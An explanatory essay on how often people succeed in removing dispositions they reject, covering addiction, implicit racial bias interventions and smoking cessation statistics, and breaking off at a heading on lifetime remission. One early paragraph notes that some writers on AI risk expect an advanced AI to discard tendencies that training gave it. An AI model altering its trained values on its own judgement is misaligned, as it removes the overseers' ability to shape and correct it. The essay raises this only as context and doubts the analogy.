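# How often people succeed in removing dispositions they reject

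## What it means to reject a disposition and to remove it

A disposition is a lasting tendency to feel, think or act in a certain way when the occasion arises. Fears, cravings, habits, biases and character traits are all dispositions, and most people can name one in themselves that they think they should not have. If they still think so on reflection, it is a rejected (or unendorsed) disposition. Psychologists, doctors and religious teachers have long tried to help people remove rejected dispositions, and have left a large but patchy record of how often it works.

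In *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?*, the philosopher Owen Flanagan gives an unusually exact account of his own addiction to alcohol and clonazepam, a prescription sedative. In the last months of his drinking, he would wake at about 6:15, swear that yesterday had been the last time, make coffee and pace. By 6:56 he had driven to a petrol station, where he bought beer at seven. He had sincerely told his family and mental health professionals that he wanted to stop, and he had stopped many times, once for seven years. The notes to a podcast interview about his later book of the same title describe him as 18 years sober.

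The seven-year break ended in relapse, the return of the old behaviour or feeling after a period of success. The 18 years without a drink could have come from either removal or suppression. Removal means that the tendency is gone and does not come back under stress, in a new setting or over time, even though the person makes no effort to keep it away. If the tendency remains but effort, avoidance or continued treatment keeps it out of behaviour, it has only been suppressed.

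This record matters to some writers on AI risk because they expect an advanced AI to reflect on the tendencies training gave it and discard those it does not endorse. Humans are the only reflective agents with a long history of attempting something similar. It is a separate question whether that history is any guide to a system that could alter its own workings directly.

### Desires about desires

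The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind of inner conflict in 1971, and a course summary from Pomona College sets out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is more specific, a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates a second-order desire without a second-order volition with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug.

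Frankfurt then compares two addicts with the same physical condition. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win, though it never does. He can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may be just as torn about taking the drug, but he has no view about which desire should win, so only the unwilling addict rejects a disposition. The rejection need not be moral or even well considered. Frankfurt allows that people can form preferences about their desires capriciously and be as divided about them as about anything else.

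The unwilling addict wants the craving not to be the desire that moves him, which is less than wanting it removed. A drinker who craves alcohol all day but does not drink has the will he wants that day, so suppression would satisfy him. The conflict can also end if he comes to accept the craving. Frankfurt's third character, the willing addict, is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but the man has no inner conflict. An unwilling addict who comes to share this attitude has reached re-endorsement, which means his judgement has changed while the craving remains.

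The psychologist Gene Heyman (2017) proposed a stricter, testable version of Frankfurt's idea, which addicts satisfy if they do not want to desire drugs and then stop craving them. He argues that smokers and heroin addicts can do this, because their cravings rise and fall with the availability of the drug. This is decent evidence that craving is not a constant, irresistible pressure, but it is weak evidence of removal, since a craving that fades when the drug is unavailable may well return once it is available again.

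### Responses that outlast belief

Many rejected dispositions are not desires in the ordinary sense. For example, the Grand Canyon has a glass-floored walkway some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold them, yet some of them freeze and clutch the rail. Tamar Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, coined the word "alief" for what causes this reaction despite their belief. An alief is a cluster of three things triggered together by something in the situation: a representation (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (get back). Her companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, describes it more simply as an "innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus".

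One of the experiments she relies on shows how little the response depends on the facts. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues had people watch an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles. The subjects then chose which bottle got the label "sucrose, table sugar" and which got a label reading "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The word "cyanide" was enough to make them noticeably reluctant to drink anything sweetened from the second bottle, even though they knew it held sugar and the label, read properly, was accurate.

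The philosopher H.H. Price thought that superstitious responses give way when something important is at stake. A man who avoids walking under ladders, for example, will walk under one to catch a train and feel no qualms. Gendler agrees about ladders but not about the glass walkway. If her child were in danger on the far side, she writes, she would cross, but she would still hesitate and shudder. So some dispositions drop away once the person has a good enough reason, while others persist even when the person acts well. A test has to measure more than the action to tell the two apart.

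Gendler argues that learning a belief is false normally ends the belief, but learning that an alief doesn't fit the facts may not change it, because aliefs rest on associations built up by experience (one's own or one's ancestors'). She sees two ways of living with the mismatch. A person can get used to the glass floor by walking on it, which builds new associations, or can become good at overriding the impulse. Overriding the impulse is suppression. Getting used to the floor might be removal, depending on what happens to the old associations. Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler argued in 2000, in an abstract listed on PhilArchive, that a new attitude can override an old one without replacing it. The person then holds both, and which one they endorse depends partly on whether they have the mental capacity to retrieve the new one. If that is correct, a supposedly removed attitude is most likely to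 show when people are tired, hurried or distracted.

Not everyone accepts that aliefs exist. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, reads similar cases differently. In his view, someone who sincerely judges that the races are intellectually equal but does not behave accordingly is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. He holds that sincere judgement does not automatically bring belief, and that many morally important beliefs change only "transiently, gradually, and with effort".

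The person on the glass walkway flinches whichever of these theories is right, so the dispute hardly affects how success is measured. It does affect what counts as rejecting a disposition. For Gendler, the person has made up her mind and has a leftover response to deal with. Schwitzgebel thinks that someone whose conduct keeps contradicting her judgement may not have finished making up her mind.

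### Four links between recognition and removal

For recognition to end in removal, four things have to happen. The person must notice the disposition and reject it, must try to change it, must succeed, and the change must last. Write each as a share of the people who got through the step before:

share removed = (share who reject it) × (share of those who try) × (share of those who succeed) × (share of those in whom it lasts)

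Each share counts only people who passed the previous step, so the product is exact even if the steps influence one another. The product shrinks quickly. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people have a violent temper.

| Link | Share of those remaining | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the temper and reject it | 60% | 600 |
| Try to change it | 50% | 300 |
| Succeed, so that provocation no longer enrages them | 40% | 120 |
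| Are still free of it, without effort, a year later | 25% | 30 |

None of these shares is extremely low, but the end result is 3%. Other percentages would be equally accurate. Someone running an anger course for the 300 who tried could report 40% success on the last day, or 10% a year later. Of the 600 who rejected their temper, thirty, or 5%, lost it. The 5% figure shows how often recognition leads to removal, but studies are least likely to provide it because most of them begin with people who have already decided to try.

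People can reject a disposition long before they try to remove it. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* points out that addicts spend much of their time lucid, working or hustling or worrying about a child's school, and that many decide during these calmer stretches to seek help or to quit on their own. The causes of that decision seem to be partly external. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, lists legal trouble, money and the wish for respect from one's family among the things that go with quitting. None of these requires the person to have found a new fault in the craving. A smoker may have rejected the habit for twenty years before a doctor's letter or a new baby gets them to act, so the rejection alone doesn't explain what follows.

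People leave the chain at different points, and they end up in one of five places:

- No attempt. The person never notices the disposition, or rejects it and leaves it alone.
- Re-endorsement. The person stops objecting to it.
- Suppression. The behaviour stops or becomes rarer, and the tendency remains.
- Relapse. The old behaviour or feeling returns after a period of success.
- Removal. The tendency has gone and needs no watching.

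The same person can pass through several of these, as Flanagan did. Suppression need not feel like a struggle. Flanagan reports that clonazepam immediately took away a fear of heights and closed spaces that he had never mentioned to anyone. Relief that depends on continuing to take a drug counts as suppression here, however complete it feels.

### How researchers count success

The most obvious choice in measuring success is how long to wait before checking. Flanagan broke his morning vows within an hour, but his seven-year break would have counted as a success in a trial that followed him for six months, a year or five years. A success rate therefore means very little without a stated follow-up period, and rates with different follow-up periods cannot be compared.

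People who have worked hard on a fault, or paid for help with it, have reasons to report progress even when they have made none, and they may believe what they report. Researchers can check some claims independently. *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* describes contingency management, a treatment that gives addicts small sums of money or prizes for clean urine samples. For prejudice and similar attitudes, psychologists use implicit measures, which infer an attitude from the speed or errors of a person's responses instead of asking about it. Both checks are limited. A clean sample, for example, shows that someone did not take the drug that week, but not whether they wanted to. Someone who stays clean for a prize may be suppressing a craving as strong as ever.

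A comparison group matters because people change without help. According to the same paper, there is growing evidence that contingency management improves abstinence compared with standard treatments such as counselling, which is more informative than an abstinence rate alone. In Heyman (2017), about half of the people who had ever been dependent on cocaine had stopped being dependent within four years, or roughly 16% a year, treated or not. If a clinic reported 20% recovery after twelve months without a comparison group, its treatment might have added four percentage points or fewer.

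The success rate depends most on whether we count attempts or people. Flanagan eventually succeeded, but if each of his morning vows was an attempt, a few months of them would put his success rate near zero. Most people in a population can eventually succeed even if nine in ten attempts fail. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n attempts, which passes one half at the seventh attempt and reaches 88% at the twentieth.

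Real attempts are probably not independent. Heyman found, to his surprise, that the yearly rate of quitting hardly falls over time, although one would expect it to fall as the easier cases quit and leave the harder ones. For two legal and two illegal drugs, roughly the same share of those still dependent stopped each year, however long they had been dependent. Extended forward, his fitted curves level off at 94% or higher for lifetime remission, the share of people who ever had a problem and eventually no longer have it. This figure is a projection, and a survey of the living leaves out people whom the drug killed. The three national surveys he uses for illegal drugs in general also counted people as no longer dependent if they had not met the diagnostic criteria for at least a year, which can include people who still use the drug sometimes or want it daily.

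### Which dispositions get studied

How often people appear to succeed also depends on who is studied. Follow-ups from addiction clinics typically find that patients did not stop, or stopped only for a while. Heyman points out that most addicts never go to a clinic, and that those who do are much more likely to have other psychiatric and medical problems. In the general population surveys, most people who had ever been addicted to an illegal drug no longer were. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* cites the sociologist Lee Robins's finding that only 5% of American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam remained addicted in the first year after their return.

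A similar bias probably exists across dispositions as well as across people. A woman notices that she interrupts her colleagues, dislikes it, and stops within a month. A man realises that he has been short with a neighbour because of a rumour, learns that the rumour was false, and never feels that hostility again. People don't open clinics or run trials for dispositions like these. Research concentrates on dispositions that cause serious harm and resist ordinary efforts to change them. With addiction, that resistance is almost part of the definition, since the label applies to people who carry on although the harms outweigh the benefits. The published record therefore over-represents dispositions that are hard to remove, and rates of removal taken from it are likely to be too low for human dispositions in general.

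There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people who have never noticed a fault in themselves do not volunteer for studies of how to lose it. Failures at the first link, noticing the fault, are therefore mostly missing from the record. It is hard to say which bias is larger, since easy successes are almost entirely unrecorded too.

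## Implicit racial bias

Psychologists have tried to reduce racial bias in thousands of people who never asked for help, so this research is less affected than clinic records by who comes forward. The bias is a tendency to associate White people with good things and Black people with bad things more readily than the reverse. Researchers call it implicit when they detect it with an implicit measure. Many people who show it say they reject racial prejudice, and most of them are probably sincere.

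### How the test works

The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Marini and colleagues, 2014) describes a short version with five rounds.

| Round | Trials | One key | Other key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | 16 | Black faces | White faces |
| 2 (practice) | 16 | Bad words | Good words |
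| 3 | 32 | Black faces and bad words | White faces and good words |
| 4 (practice) | 24 | White faces | Black faces |
| 5 | 32 | White faces and bad words | Black faces and good words |

Only rounds 3 and 5 count towards the score. Someone who readily connects White people with good things will find round 3 easier and get through it faster. The score, D, is the difference in speed, adjusted for how much the person's times vary:

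D = (average time in round 5 − average time in round 3) ÷ (standard deviation of the person's times in both rounds)

Suppose someone takes 900 milliseconds on average in round 5 and 720 in round 3, with a standard deviation of 400. Their score is 180 ÷ 400, or 0.45. Zero means no difference in speed, and a negative score means the person was faster when Black faces shared a key with good words. In the four studies that Lai and colleagues ran in 2014, people who received no intervention averaged between 0.42 and 0.50.

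People take the test without giving an opinion about race, and their opinions have little effect on the result. A student who has watched hundreds of films with Black criminals may find "Black" and "bad" easy to pair while judging the pairing false and unfair, much as Gendler's visitors fear a walkway they believe is safe. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in a sequel with the same main title, *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, asked nearly 5,000 students how far they agreed with statements such as that avoiding prejudice was personally important to them. The average answer was 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who agreed more strongly reported less preference for White people (a correlation of −0.30), but their IAT scores were barely lower (−0.09). A correlation that small accounts for less than 1% of the differences in scores, so knowing that someone rejects prejudice barely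 helps predict their score.

### What lowers the score at once

The 2014 paper reports a contest in which teams of researchers submitted 17 interventions for lowering IAT scores and could revise them between studies. Most of the interventions took about five minutes. The 17,021 participants were non-Black Americans who had volunteered through a research website. Eight interventions lowered scores when participants took the test immediately afterwards.

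The most effective intervention was a story in which a White man brutally assaults the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue. It lowered bias scores by 0.49 standard deviations compared with no intervention. (Psychologists write this as d = 0.49, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate.) A simulated dodgeball game with loyal Black teammates and cheating White opponents lowered scores by 0.45. Practising only the round that pairs Black faces with good words lowered them by 0.40, and an if-then plan, in which people resolved to respond to a Black face by thinking "good", lowered them by 0.38.

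Appeals to egalitarian values did much worse. Listing injustices that White people had inflicted on Black people (0.05) and showing a cheerful video meant to convey common humanity (0.00) had little or no effect. In one study, people who wrote a short essay in favour of treating all people and groups equally scored slightly higher than people who did nothing.

Two of the failed interventions come closest to asking people to recognise a disposition and reject it. In one, participants rated how important being egalitarian was to them and then described a time when they had failed to be. The effects in two studies were 0.18 and 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. In the other, participants read an article about biases that operate outside awareness, and the effects were 0.08 and 0.09. So five minutes of thinking about their own possible bias, or their failure to be fair, changed participants'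 scores little, if at all.

One appeal to values did succeed. Participants' scores fell by 0.29 after they read and summarised a case for multiculturalism. However, the experimenters also told them to think "Black = Good" during the test, which could explain the whole effect. Several other successful interventions included a similar instruction. For example, participants who read the assault story were told to keep it in mind during the test.

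The successful interventions mostly gave people pairings of Black with good and White with bad, involved them personally, or told them what to do when a face appeared. Pairing White with bad seems to matter. When one team had participants imagine a post-apocalyptic camp with mostly Black friends, the effect was 0.12. When the team added White enemies, the effect rose to 0.73, although it was only 0.21 in the next study. The score compares attitudes toward the two groups, so it falls if people come to think worse of White people, which is presumably not what someone who rejects racial prejudice wants. No intervention consistently changed the racial preferences people reported when asked directly.

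### What is left after a day or two

In 2016 Lai and colleagues tested whether the reductions lasted. They took the eight successful interventions and a ninth, sham one, and ran two studies with 6,321 non-Black students in total. Students took the IAT right after the intervention and again in a second session, on average about three days later in the first study and two days later in the second. The combined results, as differences from students who had no intervention, were:

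| Intervention | Effect at once (d) | Effect after the delay (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for faking the test (sham) | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Assault and rescue story | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| If-then plan | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practising the reverse pairing | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Dodgeball game | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Friends and enemies after a nuclear war | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Case for multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pressing a key for Black faces with good words | 0.26 | 0.09 |
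| Memorising words shown with faces | 0.15 | 0.01 |

All nine interventions lowered scores immediately, but none had a reliable effect after the delay. The average effect of the eight real interventions fell from 0.35 to 0.06. The if-then plan came closest to having a lasting effect, but its result missed the strict threshold that Lai and colleagues had set because they were running so many tests, and they think it was probably a fluke. Students who came back sooner showed no larger effect than those who came back later, which suggests that most of the effect had disappeared within about a day.

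The larger study had roughly 500 students in each group, enough to detect a lasting effect of about 0.2 most of the time, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. An intervention that removed the bias, however, would have left an average score near zero. The average score of students who read the assault story fell from 0.58 to 0.27 and then rose to 0.43, while students who had no intervention ended at 0.48.

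The sham intervention gives reason to doubt even the immediate reductions. Experimenters told students to slow down when Black faces and bad words shared a key, and to speed up when White faces and bad words did. In the larger study this brought the average down to −0.16, an apparent preference for Black people and a far bigger change than any real intervention produced. The students had learned to handle the task differently, since a few minutes of coaching had surely not reversed their racial associations. Two days later they no longer handled it that way. Some of the real interventions may also have changed only how people handled the test, particularly the if-then plan, which gives people a response to rehearse during it. If so, the immediate reductions were a brief form of suppression.

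Students with a stronger personal commitment to avoiding prejudice kept no more of the reduction in bias than other students. This is only modest evidence about people who set out to change themselves, because the students took part for course credit, the researchers chose the method, and nobody asked the students to keep using it after the session.

### When the score changes, does behaviour?

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. About 63% of the studies concerned relations between groups, and the rest covered topics such as drinking, self-esteem and politics. The most effective procedures gave people a goal of responding without bias (effect size 0.29) or weakened the association directly or indirectly (0.23 each). Making people feel threatened or affirmed, or putting them in a particular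 mood, had no clear effect. The true effects are probably even smaller, because this literature contained too few statistically nonsignificant results.

The collection contains little evidence about lasting change. Only 38 of its samples, about 7%, included a measurement after the first session, and only 17 received a procedure spread over more than one session. In 2016 Lai and colleagues counted the outcomes in an earlier version of the collection. Of 22 experiments that had tested for lasting change, nine found it, seven did not and six had mixed results. These experiments cover many topics besides race and are open to the same publication bias, but they suggest that changes in an implicit measure can sometimes last.

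A lower score is useful to someone who wants to treat people fairly only if their behaviour also improves. Forscher and colleagues asked whether procedures that changed scores also changed behaviour, such as how close participants sat to a Black person. Procedures that directly weakened an association shifted behaviour by only 0.10. In the 63 samples with enough data, they found no sign that the change in score caused any change in behaviour.

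There are several possible explanations for this. Many of the behavioural measures were crude, often a single act on a single occasion, and the implicit tests are noisy, so a real link could have gone undetected. Some procedures may have changed how people performed on the test without changing the association, which Lai compares in WashU's *Change the bias, change the behavior?* to "moving the mercury around within a thermometer" without changing the temperature of the room. Forscher and colleagues also consider that these associations may not cause behaviour, and may instead be a kind of scar left by concepts that society keeps pairing together. They admit that this does not fit all the evidence, since experiments that create new associations have produced stronger evidence that implicit and explicit attitudes influence each other.

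Lai advises limiting when the bias can affect behavior rather than trying to remove it. For example, an employer can set the requirements for a job before reading applications, just as someone who eats too many cookies can keep none at home and avoid driving past the bakery. In the terms used here, this is suppression, and it may be a good solution for someone who only wants to act fairly.

### The habit-breaking training

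The strongest evidence that people can lastingly lower their own scores comes from a training course that treats prejudice as a bad habit. Participants learn how bias arises and where they may be prone to it, then learn techniques to use in daily life. According to *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, these include replacing stereotyped responses, picturing people who contradict the stereotype, learning personal details about individuals, taking their perspective and seeking more contact with the stereotyped group. The original course took about an hour, but participants were supposed to keep using the techniques afterwards, so it is much closer than a five-minute game to how someone would work on a disposition they reject.

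Patricia Devine and colleagues ran the first trial in 2012, with 91 students. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* (Cox, 2022) reports that trained students' IAT scores fell and were still lower eight weeks later, while the control group's scores did not fall. Trained students also became more aware that they might show bias without meaning to, and more concerned about racial bias.

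In 2017, a team led by Patrick Forscher published a larger replication, in which 302 students took the IAT every other day for two weeks. The trained students' scores fell again, but this time the control group's fell too. The gains in awareness and concern recurred. Cox attributes the control group's drop to practice, since some students took the test as many as eight times. This is plausible, because students in Lai's larger study who had no intervention dropped from 0.58 to 0.48 simply by taking the test a second time. But practice should also have lowered the first control group's scores at least a little, which makes the original result harder to interpret.

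Cox also describes a third trial, with 957 students who took the IAT two and six weeks after the training. Only the trained group's scores fell. Two to three years later, 320 of the students did a task that measures how far people avoid stereotyped assumptions, and the trained students stereotyped less. The earlier fall in their IAT scores statistically accounted for part of this difference, a link that the 2019 meta-analysis did not find.

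If these results are right, they are an important exception to the pattern of rapid fading, but Cox helped develop the training and delivers it to organisations, and does not say how large the fall in scores was. The review *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* describes the eight-week result as not reproduced. Another review, *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* (FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019), found no intervention reliable enough to recommend for practical use. Of three trials of the training, two support a lasting reduction in scores and one does not, and the largest comes from the training's developers.

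The evidence on conduct is somewhat better. One to two years after the 2017 trial, its participants received an email that appeared to come from the student newspaper, inviting comments on an editorial titled "Racial stereotypes are useful tools". Among the 79 who took part, trained and untrained students disagreed with the editorial equally, but trained students were 64% more likely to write a reply for publication. In another trial, researchers randomly assigned 92 university science and engineering departments to a version of the training about gender bias or to no training. Staff in the trained departments later reported that they fitted in better and that colleagues respected their work more.

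The newspaper result shows that trained students behaved differently from the control group, even though IAT scores had fallen by similar amounts in both groups and there was no clear difference in the bias itself. Cox describes breaking the habit as taking sustained effort. By the definition used here, people who are still making that effort have not yet removed the disposition, even if they have become much better at acting on their values.

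### An unreliable test, the surroundings, or too small a dose

Researchers disagree about why scores return to where they were. One possibility is that the IAT is too unreliable to measure an individual's bias well. When students in Lai's larger study took it twice, a few days apart, their scores correlated at only about 0.25, compared with 0.86 for racial preferences they reported directly. If scores are normally distributed, someone who scores in the more biased half on one occasion has about a 58% chance of doing so again on the next, where chance alone would give 50%. For self-reported preferences, the figure is about 83%.

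Lai and colleagues suggest that the shortened test or the interventions may have weakened the correlation. The interventions can't explain much of the weakness, since their effects had gone by the second session. Forscher and colleagues also found a low average correlation for implicit measures among samples tested before and after a procedure. It was 0.35 (57 samples), compared with 0.74 for explicit measures (24 samples). They note that the IAT is usually more reliable than other implicit tests. Lai's group has since worked on improving reliability by modelling a person's performance across repeated tests, according to his research page at WashU.

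Low reliability makes it almost impossible to tell from one test whether a particular person has lost their bias. It could also hide a real link between changes in score and changes in conduct. But it cannot explain why the group averages rose again after the immediate reductions, because random errors largely cancel out across 500 students and the same test detected those reductions.

The psychologist Keith Payne and his colleagues offer a different explanation, the "bias of crowds" model, in which an IAT score mostly reflects what a person's surroundings bring to mind at that moment. Individual scores vary from day to day, but the average for a place stays stable because the place does. In 2019 Heidi Vuletich and Payne reanalysed Lai's larger study, which covered 17 American universities. They found that campus averages returned to their earlier levels while individual students' scores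 moved mostly at random. On this view, the students had no fixed personal level of bias to return to, and the campus averages recovered because a short intervention did not change the campus.

The pattern does not prove this explanation, because it would also appear if every student had a stable bias and the test measured it badly. Individual scores would still vary from one test to the next, and campus averages would stay stable because the errors cancel out. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether the surroundings predict the averages. Vuletich and Payne did find higher averages on campuses with more signs of racial inequality, but the differences between campuses were small. In the original analysis, the university a student attended accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores.

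The two accounts also make different predictions about people whose surroundings change for a long time. Lai and colleagues list several studies in which scores fell during a prolonged experience, such as having a roommate of another race or taking a semester-long class on prejudice. Most of these studies measured bias only during the experience, so they fit the surroundings account but can't show whether the change outlasts the surroundings. In one exception, sixth-graders who spent six months learning about the music and culture of Cape Verde showed less bias against dark skin for up to two years after the programme ended.

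The Cape Verde result also supports the simplest explanation, that most interventions have been far too short. Five minutes is unlikely to undo a lifelong habit, and hardly any of the studies in the meta-analysis went beyond one session. In 2016 Lai and colleagues knew of no systematic test of brief interventions repeated at intervals, which is how people learn most other things. They were not convinced that longer or repeated interventions would be enough, because at the time larger trials had failed to confirm the effect of the hour-long habit-breaking course. They also suggested that children may change more easily than adults, which would make the Cape Verde programme a poor guide to what adults can do.

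I would give dose and surroundings more weight than unreliability as reasons for the rebound, but the data do not clearly separate the three.

### Slow change across the population

Average scores on tests of implicit racial bias have changed over the years without any single intervention, so the bias is not fixed, at least at the level of a society. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have tracked implicit attitudes among large numbers of people who take the tests online. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* summarises 13 years of such data, in which attitudes and stereotypes about race, gender and sexual orientation became more egalitarian, while negative attitudes towards elderly and disabled people did not.

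The trend does not show that individuals changed themselves, because different people take the test each year and the average can fall as younger people who grew up with different associations take it. The trend fits the surroundings account fairly well, although any single change in the surroundings may have little effect. For example, Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek found that racial attitudes barely changed during Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and early presidency, even though he was a prominent Black man who contradicted common stereotypes.

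The trend is also hard to attribute to people's disapproval of their own biases. Most people would presumably reject a bias against disabled people as readily as one against Black people, but only the racial bias has declined.

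## Smoking, alcohol and other drugs

Researchers can find out whether someone still smokes much more easily than whether they still have a racial bias. Most smokers say they want to stop, many try every year, and researchers can ask them later whether they succeeded. National surveys therefore cover almost every step from rejecting the habit to getting rid of it. However, they rarely measure craving, so someone who still wants a cigarette every morning can count as having quit.

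### From wanting to quit to quitting

In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024) used a 2022 household survey to estimate the main steps in quitting among American smokers. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Prevention & Early Detection Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) has 2024 figures from the same annual survey.

| Step | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to stop smoking completely | 67.7% | no figure |
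| Tried to quit in the past year | 53.3% | 55% |
| Quit in the past year and stayed off for at least six months | 8.8% | 11% |

An attempt here means going more than a day without smoking in order to quit. About one in six of those who tried in 2022 succeeded, and about one in five in 2024. Both shares are rough, because someone who quit last month counts as having tried but hasn't had time to reach the six months that count as success. Someone who tried five times in the year counts only once, so the success rate per attempt may be much lower than one in six. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the 2024 figures are adjusted for age. The National Cancer Institute, using the same survey, puts the 2022 success rate at 9.6%.

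The share of smokers who want to quit is a poor guide to the share who succeed. In 2022, 64.3% of smokers who had not finished high school wanted to quit, as did 67.8% of those with a graduate degree, but 4.0% of the first group had quit, compared with 16.8% of the second. Those with a graduate degree were more likely to have tried (64.9% against 47.7%) and much more likely to succeed when they tried. The gap was smaller in 2024, when the shares who had quit were 8% and 16%.

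Menthol smokers were more likely than other smokers to want to quit (72.2% against 65.4%) and to try (57.3% against 50.4%), but the survey found no clear difference in how many succeeded. VanFrank and colleagues suggest this may be because fewer menthol smokers used treatment.

Some smokers don't reject the habit. *Quitting intentions, attempts and success among people who smoke* (Greenhalgh, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019, last updated in 2025) cites a 2020 survey of regular smokers in four countries, in which 70.6% would rather quit, 21.5% would rather carry on and 8.0% were unsure. The 21.5% sound like Frankfurt's willing addict, although some of them may have come to prefer smoking only after failing to give it up. Surveying people only once cannot detect this kind of re-endorsement.

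### What medication and counselling add

In the 2022 survey, 38.3% of people who had recently tried to quit smoking had used medication or counselling. Only 5.3% had used both, although the two work best together. The national success rates therefore mostly reflect attempts made without either.

The same survey can't measure how much treatment helps, because people who use it differ from people who don't. Smokers aged 45 to 64 were more likely to use treatment than those aged 25 to 44 (46.8% against 30.9%) but less than half as likely to have quit (5.6% against 12.4%). This isn't evidence that treatment does harm, because older smokers have often smoked for decades, and many presumably turn to medication after failing to quit without help.

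*Using a quitline plus low-cost nicotine replacement therapy to help disadvantaged smokers* describes 1,000 smokers who received telephone support and low-cost nicotine replacement, and a comparison group of 377. If everyone the researchers lost touch with is counted as still smoking, 30.9% of the treated group had quit at six months, compared with 21.2% of the comparison group. At twelve months the figures were 22.3% and 19.1%, so the gap had shrunk from about ten percentage points to about three, a difference that could be due to chance.

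Treated smokers were also more likely to try to quit (76.9% against 68.4%), so some of the gain came from more people trying. Nicotine replacement is an odd kind of success because it supplies the drug by another route. The craving is suppressed while someone depends on a patch, and may or may not be gone when the patches stop.

### How many attempts it takes

Health organisations have commonly told smokers to expect between five and fourteen attempts before they quit for good. Most such figures come from asking former smokers how often they tried, which leaves out people who are still trying and failing. People also forget some of their attempts. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite English research in which many failed attempts went unreported, especially those that were brief or happened long ago.

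The Ontario Tobacco Survey avoided part of the problem by interviewing smokers every six months for up to three years. Of these smokers, 1,277 made a total of 3,362 serious attempts to quit. In 170 of these attempts (5.1%), the person went a full year without smoking, which counted as success. Researchers used these data to estimate how many attempts a smoker needs on average, and their four estimates differed widely.

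| Assumption | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Count only people who succeeded, and trust their memory of earlier attempts | about 6 |
| Every attempt has the same 5.1% chance | 19.6 |
| The chance changes with each attempt seen during the study | 29.6 |
| The same, but numbering attempts from the first one the person remembers | 142 |

The lowest figure is too low because it ignores people who never succeeded. The highest is probably too high because the survey left out smokers who had quit easily before it began, which makes early attempts look less successful than they are. The researchers preferred 29.6 attempts, which they calculated using a life table with attempts in place of years of life. They found the share of people who succeeded at their first observed attempt, the share of the rest who succeeded at their second, and so on. From those shares they estimated how many attempts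 a typical group would take to quit.

The second row uses a 5% chance of success for every attempt, so the chance of having quit after n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 79% after 30. The average number of attempts needed is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. This is higher than the halfway point of 14 because a few people need a great many attempts.

This calculation is wrong when smokers differ in their chance of quitting. Suppose that a fifth of smokers have a 21% chance at each attempt and the other four fifths have a 1% chance. The average chance at the first attempt is still 5%, but the results soon diverge from those for a group in which everyone has a 5% chance.

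| Attempts made | Have quit, if everyone has a 5% chance | Have quit, if a fifth have 21% and the rest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 30% |
| 30 | 79% | 41% |

In the mixed group, almost everyone who finds quitting easy has quit by the fourteenth attempt. The next attempt succeeds only about 1.2% of the time, although nobody's own chance has changed. The average number of attempts needed in the mixed group rises to about 81, because most of its members need 100 on average.

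The Ontario smokers behaved more like the mixed group. Their first observed attempt succeeded 11% of the time, their second 5%, and later ones even less often. The average of 30 attempts is therefore a poor guide to how many any one person will need. By one estimate, between 40% and 52% of former smokers quit on their first serious attempt, while others may fail hundreds of times. The average is also uncertain because people in the study made only two or three attempts each on average, so it depends heavily on the few who made many.

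Success rates may fall over repeated attempts because failing makes the next attempt harder, or because the people who find quitting easy succeed early and leave the group. The evidence is mixed. In *If at first you don't succeed, when should you try again?*, Jackson, West and Brown (2020) found that among 823 smokers who had failed and tried again, 13.8% of those who waited less than three months succeeded, compared with 19.0% of those who waited six to twelve, a difference that could be due to chance. *Use of e-Cigarettes in Cigarette Smoking Cessation*, an analysis of an American trial of quitting apps, found that each extra attempt lowered the odds of having quit at twelve months by only about 0.1%. *Characteristics and Predictors of Abstinence Among Smokers of a Smoking Cessation Clinic* reports that patients in Hunan, China, did better if they had tried more often before. None of these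 results suggests that failure itself does much damage, so the early departure of people who quit easily probably explains more of the decline.

If the people who find quitting easiest quit first, the remaining smokers should find it harder to quit as smoking declines, but Greenhalgh and colleagues find no good evidence that they do. In several countries the remaining smokers have come to smoke less and are keener to quit. Higher prices and smoking bans may have made quitting easier for everyone over the same period. The studies may also have missed a change because they mostly measured how much people smoked and whether they wanted to stop, which the American figures show are poor predictors of who succeeds.

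### Remission over a lifetime

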